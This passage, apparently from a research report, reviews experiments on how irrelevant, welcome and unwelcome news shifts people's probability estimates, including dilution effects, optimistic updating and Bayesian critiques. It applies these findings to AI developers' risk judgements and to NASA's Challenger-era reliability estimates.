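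Albertazzi and colleagues report that the effect disappears when the message replaces the neutral clues. The pull towards 50% became much weaker, but people still changed their estimates in 61.7% of the rounds in which they had learned nothing. Many of these changes must have been small. The slider had no visible starting position, so a participant who wanted to repeat her last answer may have had to find the same spot again.

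If people change their answers about 62% of the time after no news, the 68% rate after irrelevant news in Kieren and Weber's experiment is not very surprising. The two experiments differ too much to subtract one rate from the other, but any study of AI developers would need a similar control group that gives a second estimate after hearing no news. Otherwise, researchers might mistake changes that would have happened anyway for reactions to the news.

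Albertazzi and colleagues also simulated people who collect clues until they are 95% sure of the answer. Half of them had finished after 45 rounds with the "no new clue" message, and after 78 with neutral clues. A safety team that had to reach a fixed level of confidence before a launch would therefore launch later if its briefings were full of irrelevant detail, which is an argument for filtering it out. A team with a fixed launch date would instead have to decide with less confidence than its evidence justified.

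### Older studies of dilution

Psychologists have known for decades that useless information can weaken the effect of useful information. In a 1975 study by Shanteau, an experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. After two white beads, people put the chance that the beads came from the mostly white box at 69.3% on average, where Bayes' rule gives 84%. The experimenter then drew one white and one red bead, which together favor neither box, and the average fell to 64.0%. A second such pair lowered it to 60.6%.

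Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found something similar in 1981 when people made predictions about other people. Details that didn't predict a person's behaviour weakened the effect of information that did, which the researchers called the dilution effect. Participants in their studies read everything at once and then made a single judgement. Participants in the Siena experiment gave a new estimate after each clue, so Albertazzi and colleagues could see the belief weaken right after the irrelevant clue.

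The averaging explanation from Troutman and Shanteau's 1977 study implies that irrelevant news should matter less when a belief is based on more evidence. The Siena results only partly fit this explanation, because people reading the story often went back to 50% even from strong beliefs, which normally take several clues to build up.

Another explanation is that people treat whatever they are told as relevant because they expect others to tell them only what matters. Igou and Bless (2005) argue in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* that this expectation comes from the rules of everyday conversation. Their participants judged a product from good or bad information about it, and the judgements were more moderate when irrelevant information was added. This seems likely to matter in a company, where a colleague has usually chosen what goes into a briefing. If a slide about customer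 satisfaction appears in a safety review, people may reasonably look for a connection to safety and find one.

Conversation cannot easily explain all the results, since many participants in Siena lost confidence even though they knew the probabilities. Still, they may have thought the experimenters had some reason for showing them a clue, a possibility that Albertazzi and colleagues leave open.

In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart conclude from two experiments that irrelevant details affect predictions about a person by changing how well that person seems to fit a category. A detail that makes the person look less typical weakens the prediction, and one that makes the person look more typical can strengthen it. Suppose a reviewer has good evidence that a developer is careful and then notices that its safety report is beautifully laid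 out. The layout may carry no information about the system, but it fits the image of a careful company and could make the reviewer more confident. Irrelevant news therefore does not always pull estimates towards 50%.

### Tone, trust and old news

Some news is uninformative because it is false. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) ran online experiments in which people received false information as either numbers or stories. The false numbers had little or no effect on their beliefs. The false stories had a substantial effect, but it vanished when the researchers replaced stories that praised or criticised with more neutral ones.

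This is consistent with the Siena experiment, where neutral clues changed beliefs only by making people less certain. Beliefs seem to move in a particular direction only when the news has a favourable or unfavourable tone, which is also what Kieren and Weber found with gains and losses. So if a developer refutes an alarming story about its system, some of the alarm might remain, among its own staff as well as the public.

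Tone differs slightly from valence, however. A glowing story about a rival's product has a favourable tone, but a company's employees may hate reading it. If the story still improved their opinion of the product, the cause would be its tone rather than their wishes. Musolff and colleagues' result concerns tone, so it is not evidence of wishful thinking.

Political news makes it easier to tell whether people are believing what they prefer or merely mistaking cheerful news for evidence, because the same statement pleases one side and annoys the other. Thaler used this in *The Fake News Effect* (2024), an experiment on trust in news. According to Albertazzi and colleagues' summary, politically welcome but uninformative signals affected both how credible people thought a source was and what they believed afterwards. People making that mistake would have no reason to respond along party lines.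 Of these experiments, Thaler's is the most direct evidence that preferences themselves can change beliefs even when the news carries no information.

His result also suggests a delayed effect. Suppose a safety team hears from two groups of outside testers, and one group brings news that is pleasant but irrelevant. If the team comes to trust that group more, it will give too much weight to the group's next finding, which may be informative. The risk estimate could stay the same on the day of the pleasant news and change weeks later, so comparing estimates from immediately before and after the news would miss the effect. AI safety differs from party politics, but people in the field do have camps, and a tester's camp is often known before the results are.

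Some evidence comes from professionals with large sums at stake. Albertazzi and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Tetlock of investors who reacted to repeated news about firms, and a 2023 study by Fedyk and Hodson of reactions to recombinations of old news. They caution that old information may still be new to someone who missed it the first time. The same difficulty arose with the article on Anthropic's contractor chats. The investor studies suggest that expertise and money do not make people immune to old news, but they cannot cleanly show that everyone who traded on the news already knew it.

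Irrelevant information can also shift beliefs by changing which possibilities come to mind, a finding that Albertazzi and colleagues attribute to Conlon and Kwon (2026). A team that has just watched a film about a pandemic might think more about biological weapons and less about cyberattacks. Its risk estimates for the two harms could then move in different directions, although the film was evidence about neither.

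### What this would do to a small risk

Nearly all of these experiments began with two equally likely possibilities. AI developers usually judge risks they think are small, and for those risks the tendency to shift estimates towards 50% could matter more than the pleasantness of the news.

Suppose a team puts the chance of a dangerous flaw at 10% and then hears something irrelevant. If Kieren and Weber's coefficients applied, the weight of 0.697 on the old log-odds would by itself raise the estimate to about 18%. With the effect of the news included, the estimate would rise to 14% if the news was welcome and to 22% if it was unwelcome.

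| Estimated risk before the news | After irrelevant news with no valence | After welcome irrelevant news | After unwelcome irrelevant news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 30% | 42% |
| 10% | 18% | 14% | 22% |
| 5% | 11% | 9% | 14% |
| 1% | 4% | 3% | 5% |

After welcome news, the two influences cancel out when the estimate is 30%. Below 30%, welcome news raises the estimated risk. If developers behaved this way, welcome news that carries no information would make a team overestimate small risks, so a reviewer worried about complacency would be looking for the wrong problem.

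This illustration goes beyond what Kieren and Weber studied. Participants could reach beliefs as low as 10%, but all of them had started at 50% a few minutes earlier. Nobody tested a belief that began low and rested on months of work. Also, if the arithmetic were repeated over a long series of pleasant but irrelevant news, a team that started at 1% would end up at 30%, and no safety team appears to behave like that.

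The table may also exaggerate for technical reasons. Starting from 50%, a coefficient of 0.256 implies a rise of 6.4 points, nearly three times the average movement of 2.21 points. The gap exists partly because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability by fewer points when it starts further from 50%. The equation also had terms for age, gender and other characteristics, which the table leaves out. Careless answers would also make the weight of 0.697 too low. If someone means 80% but enters 90%, and then enters 80% in the next round, the correction looks like neglect of their earlier belief. For the better half of forecasters the weight was 0.800, which would take a 10% estimate to 15%, rather than the 18% implied by 0.697.

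A developer's estimate also might not move towards 50%. With two suspects or two urns, 50% is the obvious answer for someone who has no idea. A developer with no idea whether a system will help cause a catastrophe might say 5%, or "low", because people in her profession usually say that. Irrelevant news might then move estimates of both 1% and 20% towards 5%. None of these experiments tested this.

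A team's average estimate could rise from 10% to 18% because everyone moved up eight points, or because one member in five went back to 50% while the others stayed at 10%. The Siena results make the second explanation plausible, since nearly half the people who read neutral clues went back towards 50% and a similar share didn't change their beliefs. In a real team, the other members would presumably notice a colleague who jumped from 10% to 50% and ask her why, but they would be less likely to question a shift of eight points by everyone.

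If the valence effect carried over without the pull towards the middle, the changes would be much smaller. An estimate of 5% would fall to about 3.9% after welcome news and rise to 6.4% after unwelcome news. A published rating such as "very low" would probably stay the same in both cases.

### Whether "motivated" is the right word

Kieren and Weber's results fit people mistaking the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a payoff for evidence better than they fit pure wishful thinking. Wishful thinking alone predicts little reaction to the unpleasant payoff, but the coefficients for the pleasant and unpleasant payoffs, 0.256 and −0.258, are almost equal in size. Kieren and Weber describe the beliefs as motivated because participants stood to earn more if the asset was good.

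It is especially hard to explain by wishful thinking how the participants who only made forecasts responded. They earned nothing from the asset, so they lost nothing when it paid −1. Yet they lowered their estimates after that payoff, by slightly more than the participants with money at stake. Perhaps some of them wanted the asset to do well anyway, but it seems likelier that they mistook the minus sign for bad news about the asset.

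Any wishful thinking should show up as a difference between people who could bet and people who only made forecasts. Those who could bet reacted somewhat more to gains than to losses, while those who only made forecasts did the reverse. Overall, betting moved beliefs after middle payoffs in the optimistic direction by about 0.12 in log-odds, or 3 percentage points for someone at 50%. This effect is small and its estimate is very uncertain.

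The symmetry does not entirely rule out motives. Each participant saw only meaningless gains or only meaningless losses, so wishful thinkers in one half and people guarding against disappointment in the other could have produced the same averages.

"Motivated" is the wrong word for the Siena experiment, since nobody had a reason to want either suspect to be guilty, and people moved towards uncertainty whichever suspect they had thought more likely to be guilty. The word fits Thaler's experiment better, because the effect depended on which news was politically welcome.

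If a developer's employees misread good news because of a mistake about evidence, explaining what the news does and does not show might help, but replacing employees who own shares with outsiders would not. If they misread it because they want the product to be safe, outsiders should do better. The instructions in the experiments gave the probabilities, which left little room for interpretation. But a developer's staff have to judge whether a month of happy customers is evidence about a hidden flaw, and those who want it to be can usually find a reason to think it is.

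## Experiments with good and bad news that does carry information

Much of the news that reaches an AI developer carries at least some information about risk, so it should change the developer's estimate. The question is whether bad news changes the estimate as much as equally strong good news does. Several experiments suggest that people give good news more weight, but critics argue that some of these experiments would produce the same pattern even if everyone reasoned correctly.

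Weighing good news slightly more than bad news can matter if news keeps arriving. Suppose a team puts the chance of a dangerous flaw at 5%, then gets ten reassuring test results, each of which should halve the odds, and ten worrying ones, each of which should double them. The results cancel out, so the estimate should end at 5%. If the team gives the worrying results only 90% of their proper weight in log odds, it ends at 2.6%. A reviewer would struggle to spot this from any single step, because after one worrying result the team would say 8.9% when it should say 9.5%.

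### Estimates of personal misfortune

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 volunteers to estimate their own chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the base rate, or how often the event happens to people like them. In a second session, they estimated all 80 chances again.

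In an example from Sharot and colleagues, someone who puts her risk of cancer at 40% gets good news when she learns that the base rate is 30%. She then lowers her estimate by nine points, to 31%. Someone who starts at 10% gets bad news from the same base rate and raises her estimate by only four points, to 14%.

The volunteers revised their estimates more when their errors were larger, and this effect was stronger for good news than for bad. For every extra ten points that an estimate was above the base rate, they lowered it by about 7.2 more points, but for every extra ten points below, they raised it by only about 3.3. All 19 people showed a difference in this direction. Forgetting does not explain it, because they remembered the good and bad figures equally well. On half the trials the volunteers had to estimate their chance of avoiding the event, which rules out a simple tendency to treat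 high and low percentages differently.

If these rates are right, accurate information can make a person more optimistic overall. Suppose her risk estimates start ten points too high for half the events and ten points too low for the other half, so that she has no bias on average. After she sees the base rates, her estimates are 2.8 points too high for the first half and 6.7 points too low for the second. Every estimate has improved, but on average she now understates her risks by about two points.

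Sharot and colleagues also scanned the volunteers' brains. In people who scored high on a questionnaire about optimism, activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked how much worse the news was than they had expected less closely than in other people. This suggests that optimists process bad news differently, but a brain scan cannot show that their new estimates were wrong, because that depends on how far the estimates should have moved.

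### Beliefs about one's own rank

It is hard to say how far a person should revise an estimate about themselves after hearing a base rate, because few people think they are exactly average. Economists have avoided this problem by giving people news of known reliability about themselves. Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, had volunteers take an intelligence quiz and estimate their chance of having scored in the top half. The volunteers then received messages about whether they had, each with a 75% chance of being right. A favourable message should triple the odds of being in the top half, and an unfavourable one should cut them to a third. Volunteers revised their estimates too little after both kinds of message, especially unfavourable ones. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, reported a similar asymmetry in beliefs about intelligence and physical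 attractiveness.

Möbius and colleagues summarised updating with much the same equation as Kieren and Weber, but let the weight on evidence differ between good and bad news. Later researchers have reused this approach.

Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, notes that some later studies found a stronger response to good news, some found a stronger response to bad news, and some found no difference. He also points out that in experiments on personal traits, a difference between responses to good and bad news could partly reflect differences between the people who receive each. People who score well on an intelligence test receive more good news about their scores, and they may also handle evidence differently from people who score badly.

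### How correct reasoning can look optimistic

The misfortune experiment has drawn the heaviest criticism. Shah and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that it can show a bias in people who have none. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, set out this argument and responded to it, maintaining that the bias is real.

The experiment may misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a man thinks that the average person has a 40% chance of being robbed, but that his own chance is only 10% because he lives on a safe street. He then learns that the average is 30%. The experiment counts this as bad news because 30% is more than 10%. But he had expected the average to be 40%, so the news is good and he should lower his estimate of his own risk.

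Bayes' rule determines how far he should lower his estimate. The likelihood ratio for his knowledge of the street is his own odds of robbery divided by the odds he assigned to the average person, which is 1:9 divided by 4:6, or one sixth. Multiplying the new average's odds of 3:7 by one sixth gives him odds of 1:14, or a probability of 6.7%. This update is correct, but the experiment records it as a move of 3.3 points in the wrong direction after bad news.

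The remedy is to ask people to estimate the base rate before telling them what it is. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, did this, and people still gave more weight to good news about their own risks. Garrett and Sharot later wrote that the experiment misclassifies only a small number of trials. In an experiment they published in 2023, however, the two ways of sorting trials disagreed on a quarter of the trials they analysed, so the number may depend on the events.

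Some differences remain even when the news is sorted correctly. In the table, everyone follows Bayes' rule. Each person's guess about the average is ten points too high or too low, and everyone then learns that it is 30%.

| Likelihood ratio of what the person knows about herself | Own estimate after good news (expected 40%) | Own estimate after bad news (expected 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (safer than average) | 25.0% to 17.6%, a move of 7.4 points | 11.1% to 17.6%, a move of 6.5 points |
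| 1 (average) | 40% to 30%, a move of 10 points | 20% to 30%, a move of 10 points |
| 2 (less safe than average) | 57.1% to 46.2%, a move of 11.0 points | 33.3% to 46.2%, a move of 12.8 points |

People who think they are safer than average move further after good news even when they update without bias. Shah and colleagues simulated 52 people, nearly all with a ratio of own risk to average risk below one, and the simulated group looked optimistic. Garrett and Sharot reply that real participants have higher ratios. The average was 1.12 in their own data and 1.55 in another group's, so correct updating should have produced no asymmetry or a pessimistic one.

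This reply is weaker than it looks, because averaging ratios inflates the result. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 cancel out, but their average is 1.25. An average of 1.12 could therefore come from a group that is roughly balanced, or one that leans slightly towards thinking itself safe.

A better test calculates the correct update for every answer and compares it with the person's actual update. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux did this with 27 people in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017). On average, the participants moved 1.1 points further after good news than after bad, but under Bayes' rule they should have moved 0.9 points further after bad news. They fell short of the correct update by 3.5 points after good news and by 5.5 after bad. Garrett and Sharot found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from 32 of their volunteers.

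These comparisons are the best evidence that the bias in personal estimates is real, though they take people's statements about their own risk and the average risk at face value. They also show that updating too little is a larger error than this bias. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* likewise reports that people generally update too little, and it questions much of the evidence for optimism.

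### Rare events and crowded scales

The choice of events can create an asymmetry too. If a misfortune has a base rate of 20% and people guess at random between 0% and 100%, those who guess too high are wrong by 40 points on average and those who guess too low by 10. If everyone then moves halfway to the base rate, people who receive good news move 20 points on average and people who receive bad news move 5. For a pleasant event with the same base rate, bad news would produce the larger moves, and people would look pessimistic.

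Shah and colleagues reported such a reversal, with apparent optimism about misfortunes and pessimism about pleasant events. Garrett and Sharot attribute it to the list of events, most of which had base rates below 50%. When they simulated random guessers with that list, a false bias appeared in every run. With base rates centred on 50%, it appeared in about 5% of runs, as expected by chance. They add that some of the pleasant events, such as attending a friend's birthday party at least once in one's life, are so close to certain that good news has no room to raise the estimate.

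This problem cannot explain the rates that Sharot and colleagues measured in 2011. A person who always closes half the gap has a rate of 0.5 in both directions, even if the gaps are larger in one direction.

Garrett and Sharot then ran a new experiment with better-balanced events. They asked 142 Americans in their twenties how likely 54 everyday events were to happen to them in the next four weeks. For unpleasant events, people changed their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the changes were 8.7 and 7.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but the one for pleasant events was less than one point. Garrett and Sharot had excluded 56 of their 200 recruits because a questionnaire suggested possible depression, which left a fairly cheerful sample.

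### Events that nobody minds

If people respond asymmetrically even to news about events they don't care about, wishful thinking cannot be the reason. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran three preregistered versions of the misfortune experiment with neutral events and 300 participants in total. They found an apparent bias, but it varied across samples and methods of analysis, which they took as a sign that the experimental design is at fault.

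Garrett and Sharot disputed this in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023). They asked 100 people about events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and analysed only the events that each participant had rated as neutral. Participants changed their estimates about as much after learning that an event was more likely than they had thought as after learning that it was less likely. Garrett and Sharot also reanalysed Burton and colleagues' data, including a fourth experiment. On three of four measures, they found the effect in the first experiment but not in the other three.

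For all the experiments together, those three measures gave p-values of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Garrett and Sharot count all three as failures to find a bias, but results this close to 0.05 do not rule one out, and the fourth measure gave a p-value of 0.001. Garrett and Sharot's own experiment, unlike Burton and colleagues' three, was not preregistered. The misfortune design could still produce a small asymmetry by itself.

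In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, Coutts (2019) used a design in which the correct update is known to compare beliefs about people's own performance, beliefs with money at stake, and beliefs about neutral facts. Updating departed from Bayes' rule in much the same way in all three, so he warned against treating an asymmetry as proof of a motive. Researchers who study only welcome and unwelcome news cannot tell whether an asymmetry comes from a motive or would also appear with neutral news.

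Researchers also dispute the older finding that people think misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, found no such optimism in five studies that controlled for statistical artefacts. In two of the studies, people overestimated the probability of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. The severity of a catastrophe might therefore raise someone's estimate of its risk, regardless of what they want to be true.

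### A stake in the answer

Barron tested whether money alone produces a bias in an experiment with 222 people in London and Berlin. A computer chose between an urn with five blue balls and three red ones and an urn with the colours reversed. Participants knew how likely each urn was at the start, saw five draws, and estimated that likelihood again after each draw. Some would receive £10 if the computer had chosen the mostly blue urn and 10 pence if it had not. The others would receive 10 pence either way.

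A blue ball was good news for people who stood to gain £10 and neutral for the others, but it gave both groups the same information. Anyone who began with a one-in-six chance for the blue urn should have raised it to 25% after one blue ball. By symmetry, anyone who began at five in six should have lowered it to 75% after one red ball. Barron made 45 comparisons between groups whose evidence was equivalent in this way, and none showed a significant difference. On average, updating was close to Bayes' rule. Individuals varied widely, but he found no sizeable group who favoured good news.

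The stake did affect the estimates people reported. Participants also earned money for accuracy, so a cautious person hoping for the £10 could overstate the chance of the red urn to secure a good accuracy payment if she didn't win the £10. This hedging makes people sound more pessimistic than they are and could hide an optimistic bias. Barron measured it by asking each participant about events with known probabilities, then corrected for it. He found no asymmetry between responses to good and bad news, with or without the correction.

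His result fits the small, uncertain effect of betting in Kieren and Weber's experiment. Ten pounds is far less than the value of a senior employee's shares, and nobody has tested a stake as large as the shares.

### Good news about the world

People might lean towards beliefs that make them happy even when no money is involved. Thaler (2024), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this with questions such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for at least five years. Participants gave a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants judged which source was more likely.

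Since participants thought both directions equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust or distrust its source. The 1,521 participants rated good news 57.5% likely to be true and bad news 57.8%. Thaler had enough data to rule out an effect even a third as large as those he found elsewhere. People rated political news 5.3 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their party, and they rated news about their own performance in the experiment 8.5 points more likely to be true if they had done better than they expected.

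In a separate survey, most respondents expected good news of all these kinds to make people happier, but expected it to bias their judgement only about politics and personal performance. Thaler concludes that people don't distort a belief just because it would make them happier. He thinks they distort beliefs that serve some other purpose, such as protecting their self-image or helping them win an argument, and believing that strangers have a high survival rate does neither.

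Garrett and Sharot reported broadly similar results in 2014. The asymmetry in participants' estimates of other people's risks disappeared after accounting for what participants had believed beforehand, but the asymmetry in estimates of their own risks remained.

### Timing, memory and fear

Whether people expect to learn the truth also affects how they update. Drobner's participants updated neutrally if they expected to learn their true rank soon, but those who would never learn it gave good news more weight than bad. The prospect of being proved wrong seems to be enough to prevent this bias.

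A bias can also appear long after the news. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Zimmermann gave people feedback on an intelligence test and asked for their beliefs again a month later. Good feedback still affected their beliefs, but the effect of bad feedback had largely faded, and people were worse at recalling it. Sharot and colleagues found no such difference in memory, but they tested it on the same day. Someone who measures a developer's risk estimate the day after a worrying test result could therefore see a sensible update that later wears off.

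Fan and colleagues examine how people can come to count repeats of the same good news as separate pieces of evidence. People can make this error even if they weigh each piece of news correctly on its own. For example, a team would make this error if it discounted a third worrying article because it repeated the first, but felt reassured by each of three articles about the same good result.

Fear has opposite effects in different experiments. Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, showed people visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock. People were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them, particularly ambiguous ones. But Garrett and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, found that the usual bias towards good news vanished when people felt threatened, because they began to take bad news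 more seriously. This happened both in volunteers who expected to give a stressful speech and in firefighters on duty. The bias also faded among volunteers in France during the Covid-19 pandemic, though they had become less responsive to good news.

The difference may lie in what people were afraid of. Engelmann's participants feared the thing they were judging, so a mistaken belief brought some relief. Garrett's participants were anxious about a speech or a fire while they estimated their chances of other misfortunes, so denying those misfortunes would not have eased their anxiety. This explanation is a guess, since neither experiment compared the two kinds of fear directly.

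When people respond differently to good and bad news, it is hard to tell whether they dislike the bad news or misunderstand it. Kozakiewicz addresses this with a control condition that asks people about hypothetical signals. People who only imagine a bad result have less reason to feel hurt, so if they treat it as stronger evidence than people who actually receive it do, the recipients' feelings are a likely cause. If both groups treat it the same way, the asymmetry probably comes from a reasoning error.

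### A developer's position

Comparing a developer's position with that of these volunteers is an inference, and it gives different answers for different features of the job.

A developer's estimate of deployment risk partly reflects how good the developer's own work is. A researcher who designed a safeguard learns something about her competence when it fails. Developers can also use the estimate to persuade customers and regulators, and persuasion is the other purpose that Thaler thinks encourages bias. Experiments on personal rank and performance, such as quiz scores, are therefore a better guide to developers than experiments on robbery and illness, which concern harm to the person making the estimate.

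Money is a more doubtful cause, though critics often point to employees' shares. Barron's participants had a direct financial interest in the answer and still updated correctly. Shares may matter more when they are worth a fortune, or because owning them makes people identify with the company. The employees with the largest holdings are often those who have worked there longest, so an outsider who found a bias among them could not easily tell whether wealth or loyalty had caused it.

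The clearest reason to expect optimism is that a team may never learn whether a deployed model has a hidden flaw, just as some people in Drobner's experiment would never see their true rank. The same team should be less biased about whether a model will pass next week's test, which is one argument for asking forecasters questions whose answers will be known soon.

Safety teams also know less than laboratory participants about how reliable their news is. Möbius and colleagues told participants that each message had a 75% chance of being right. Nobody can give a safety team such a figure for a new test of deception, and Engelmann's results suggest that people more easily see what they hope to see when the evidence is ambiguous. But soon after an accident, general alarm might make a team unusually willing to accept bad news, if its members react as the firefighters did.

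Some researchers' self-image depends on the danger being real, so protecting it would not necessarily lead them to low risk estimates. Thaler's results on political beliefs suggest that such a researcher and a more optimistic colleague could each find a report more credible when it supports their own side.

The size of any effect is harder to generalize to AI developers than its direction. Suppose a team estimates a 5% chance of a flaw, and outside testers report finding none. Reliable testers would miss a flaw 20% of the time, and useless ones would always miss it. If the team thinks the testers are equally likely to be reliable or useless, its estimate should fall to 3.1%. If good news about its work makes the team 8.5 percentage points more confident that the testers are reliable, the effect Thaler found for personal performance, the estimate falls to 2.7%. The difference would hardly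 change a published rating, unless the same thing happened with every report.

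## What insiders believed in spaceflight, finance and auditing

Engineers, bankers and auditors often have careers that depend on how they judge risks in their own work, and some left evidence of those judgments. Their position was closer to an AI developer's than that of laboratory volunteers guessing the colour of an urn, who rarely have a career at stake. But no experimenter controlled the information these professionals received, and a low risk estimate in an official document may be what its author believed or only what it suited the author to write.

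### One shuttle, several failure rates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters against hot gas. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

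Feynman also collected estimates for the three main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines make a mission fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, counting only faults nobody had found yet | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
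| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman calculated his own figure from test records. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 times in the first half of that period and three in the second. Engineers were evidently fixing faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that rate equals one surprise in 500 missions. Known faults that nobody had fixed would add to the risk.

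Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, yet their estimate was 33 times lower than the Marshall engineers'. Roughly, the more an estimator had invested in the engines, the lower the estimate, as theories of motivated belief predict. But there are only a handful of estimates, some from informal conversations, and the people closest to the engines may have known about repairs that the others hadn't heard of.

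The boosters' risk could be estimated from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, for which NASA's range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant that it ought to be, they had treated a requirement as an estimate. An AI developer that sets itself a limit for acceptable risk could likewise mistake that limit for an estimate of the actual risk.

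The managers could not have learned their figure from the shuttle's flights. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew. That run had a 79% chance of happening if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and was almost certain if it was the managers' 1 in 100,000, so it was only weak evidence for the managers' figure. The loss of the next flight was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

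Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they were hardly communicating with their own engineers. His evidence does not settle which. Managers did put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, aboard Challenger, which they might have hesitated to do if they had privately expected one flight in a hundred to end in disaster. This is only slight evidence that they were sincere, because the publicity was also valuable to them.

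AI developers also have investors to reassure and executives who approve the risk estimate. They have no record comparable to the 2,900 rocket flights, so a sceptical colleague cannot check a low estimate of catastrophic risk by counting past failures.

### Damage that became normal

Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several flights before Challenger, and officials treated the survival of those flights as evidence of safety. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring a third of its radius deep. In a test, a ring had not failed until it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term, because the booster's designers had not intended the rings to erode. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

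NASA also had a mathematical model that predicted the erosion, but its makers had fitted it to data without understanding the cause. Some of the data points were twice the predicted value, so erosion on the next flight could have been double the prediction even if nothing about that flight was unusual.

Standards for the main engines slipped in a similar way. NASA had apparently begun with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time being certified. It later applied the rule to separate parts, and then found cracks in the blades of a fuel turbopump. It responded by limiting blades to 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the shortest time after which anyone had found a crack. The previous inspection of those blades had been at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have formed well before 1,375. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade counted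 as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

Feynman blamed the launch schedule for weakening standards. Engineers could not meet the original standards in time, so people gradually relaxed them, often with arguments that sounded logical. An AI developer that writes its own safety thresholds, and can rewrite them shortly before a release, is open to the same pressure.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why NASA accepted the ring damage without relying on wishful thinking. When engineers first found a damaged ring, they analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. After that they compared new damage with what they had already accepted, instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Both engineers and managers accepted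 the damage, and on her account they mostly followed the rules.

A shifting standard of comparison can do a lot of harm even when nobody is hoping for a particular answer. Suppose a team objects only if damage is more than 20% worse than last time. It would accept ten successive increases of 15%, which together make the damage about four times as bad. AI developers often judge a new model partly by comparing it with the previous one, so they could drift the same way. Replacing staff who own shares would not help much, because the new staff would inherit the same standard.

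Feynman praised the group that checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each program as if it were a hostile customer, and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious. He saw no sign that people there were gradually fooling themselves, as others in the shuttle programme had, although they worked for the same agency to the same schedule. This may be partly because engineers can run software thousands of times on the ground, whereas they learned about the booster joints largely by flying them.

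### When a near miss should be reassuring

A flight that lands safely with a damaged O-ring is a near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. The definition excludes disasters that people prevented by a heroic last-minute effort.

A near miss is a reason to raise a risk estimate, because something went wrong, and a reason to lower it, because it did not end in disaster. Suppose a team puts the chance that its seals are dangerous at 5%, and then a flight comes back with a damaged seal. Whether the team should raise or lower its estimate depends on whether it learned more from the damage or from the safe return.

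| What the team is unsure about | If the seals are dangerous | If they are safe | Likelihood ratio of the near miss | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often damage happens | Damage on 50% of flights, fatal 1 time in 10 | Damage on 5% of flights, fatal 1 time in 10 | 10 | 34% |
| How often damage is fatal | Damage on 50% of flights, fatal 1 time in 10 | Damage on 50% of flights, fatal 1 time in 100 | 0.91 | 4.6% |

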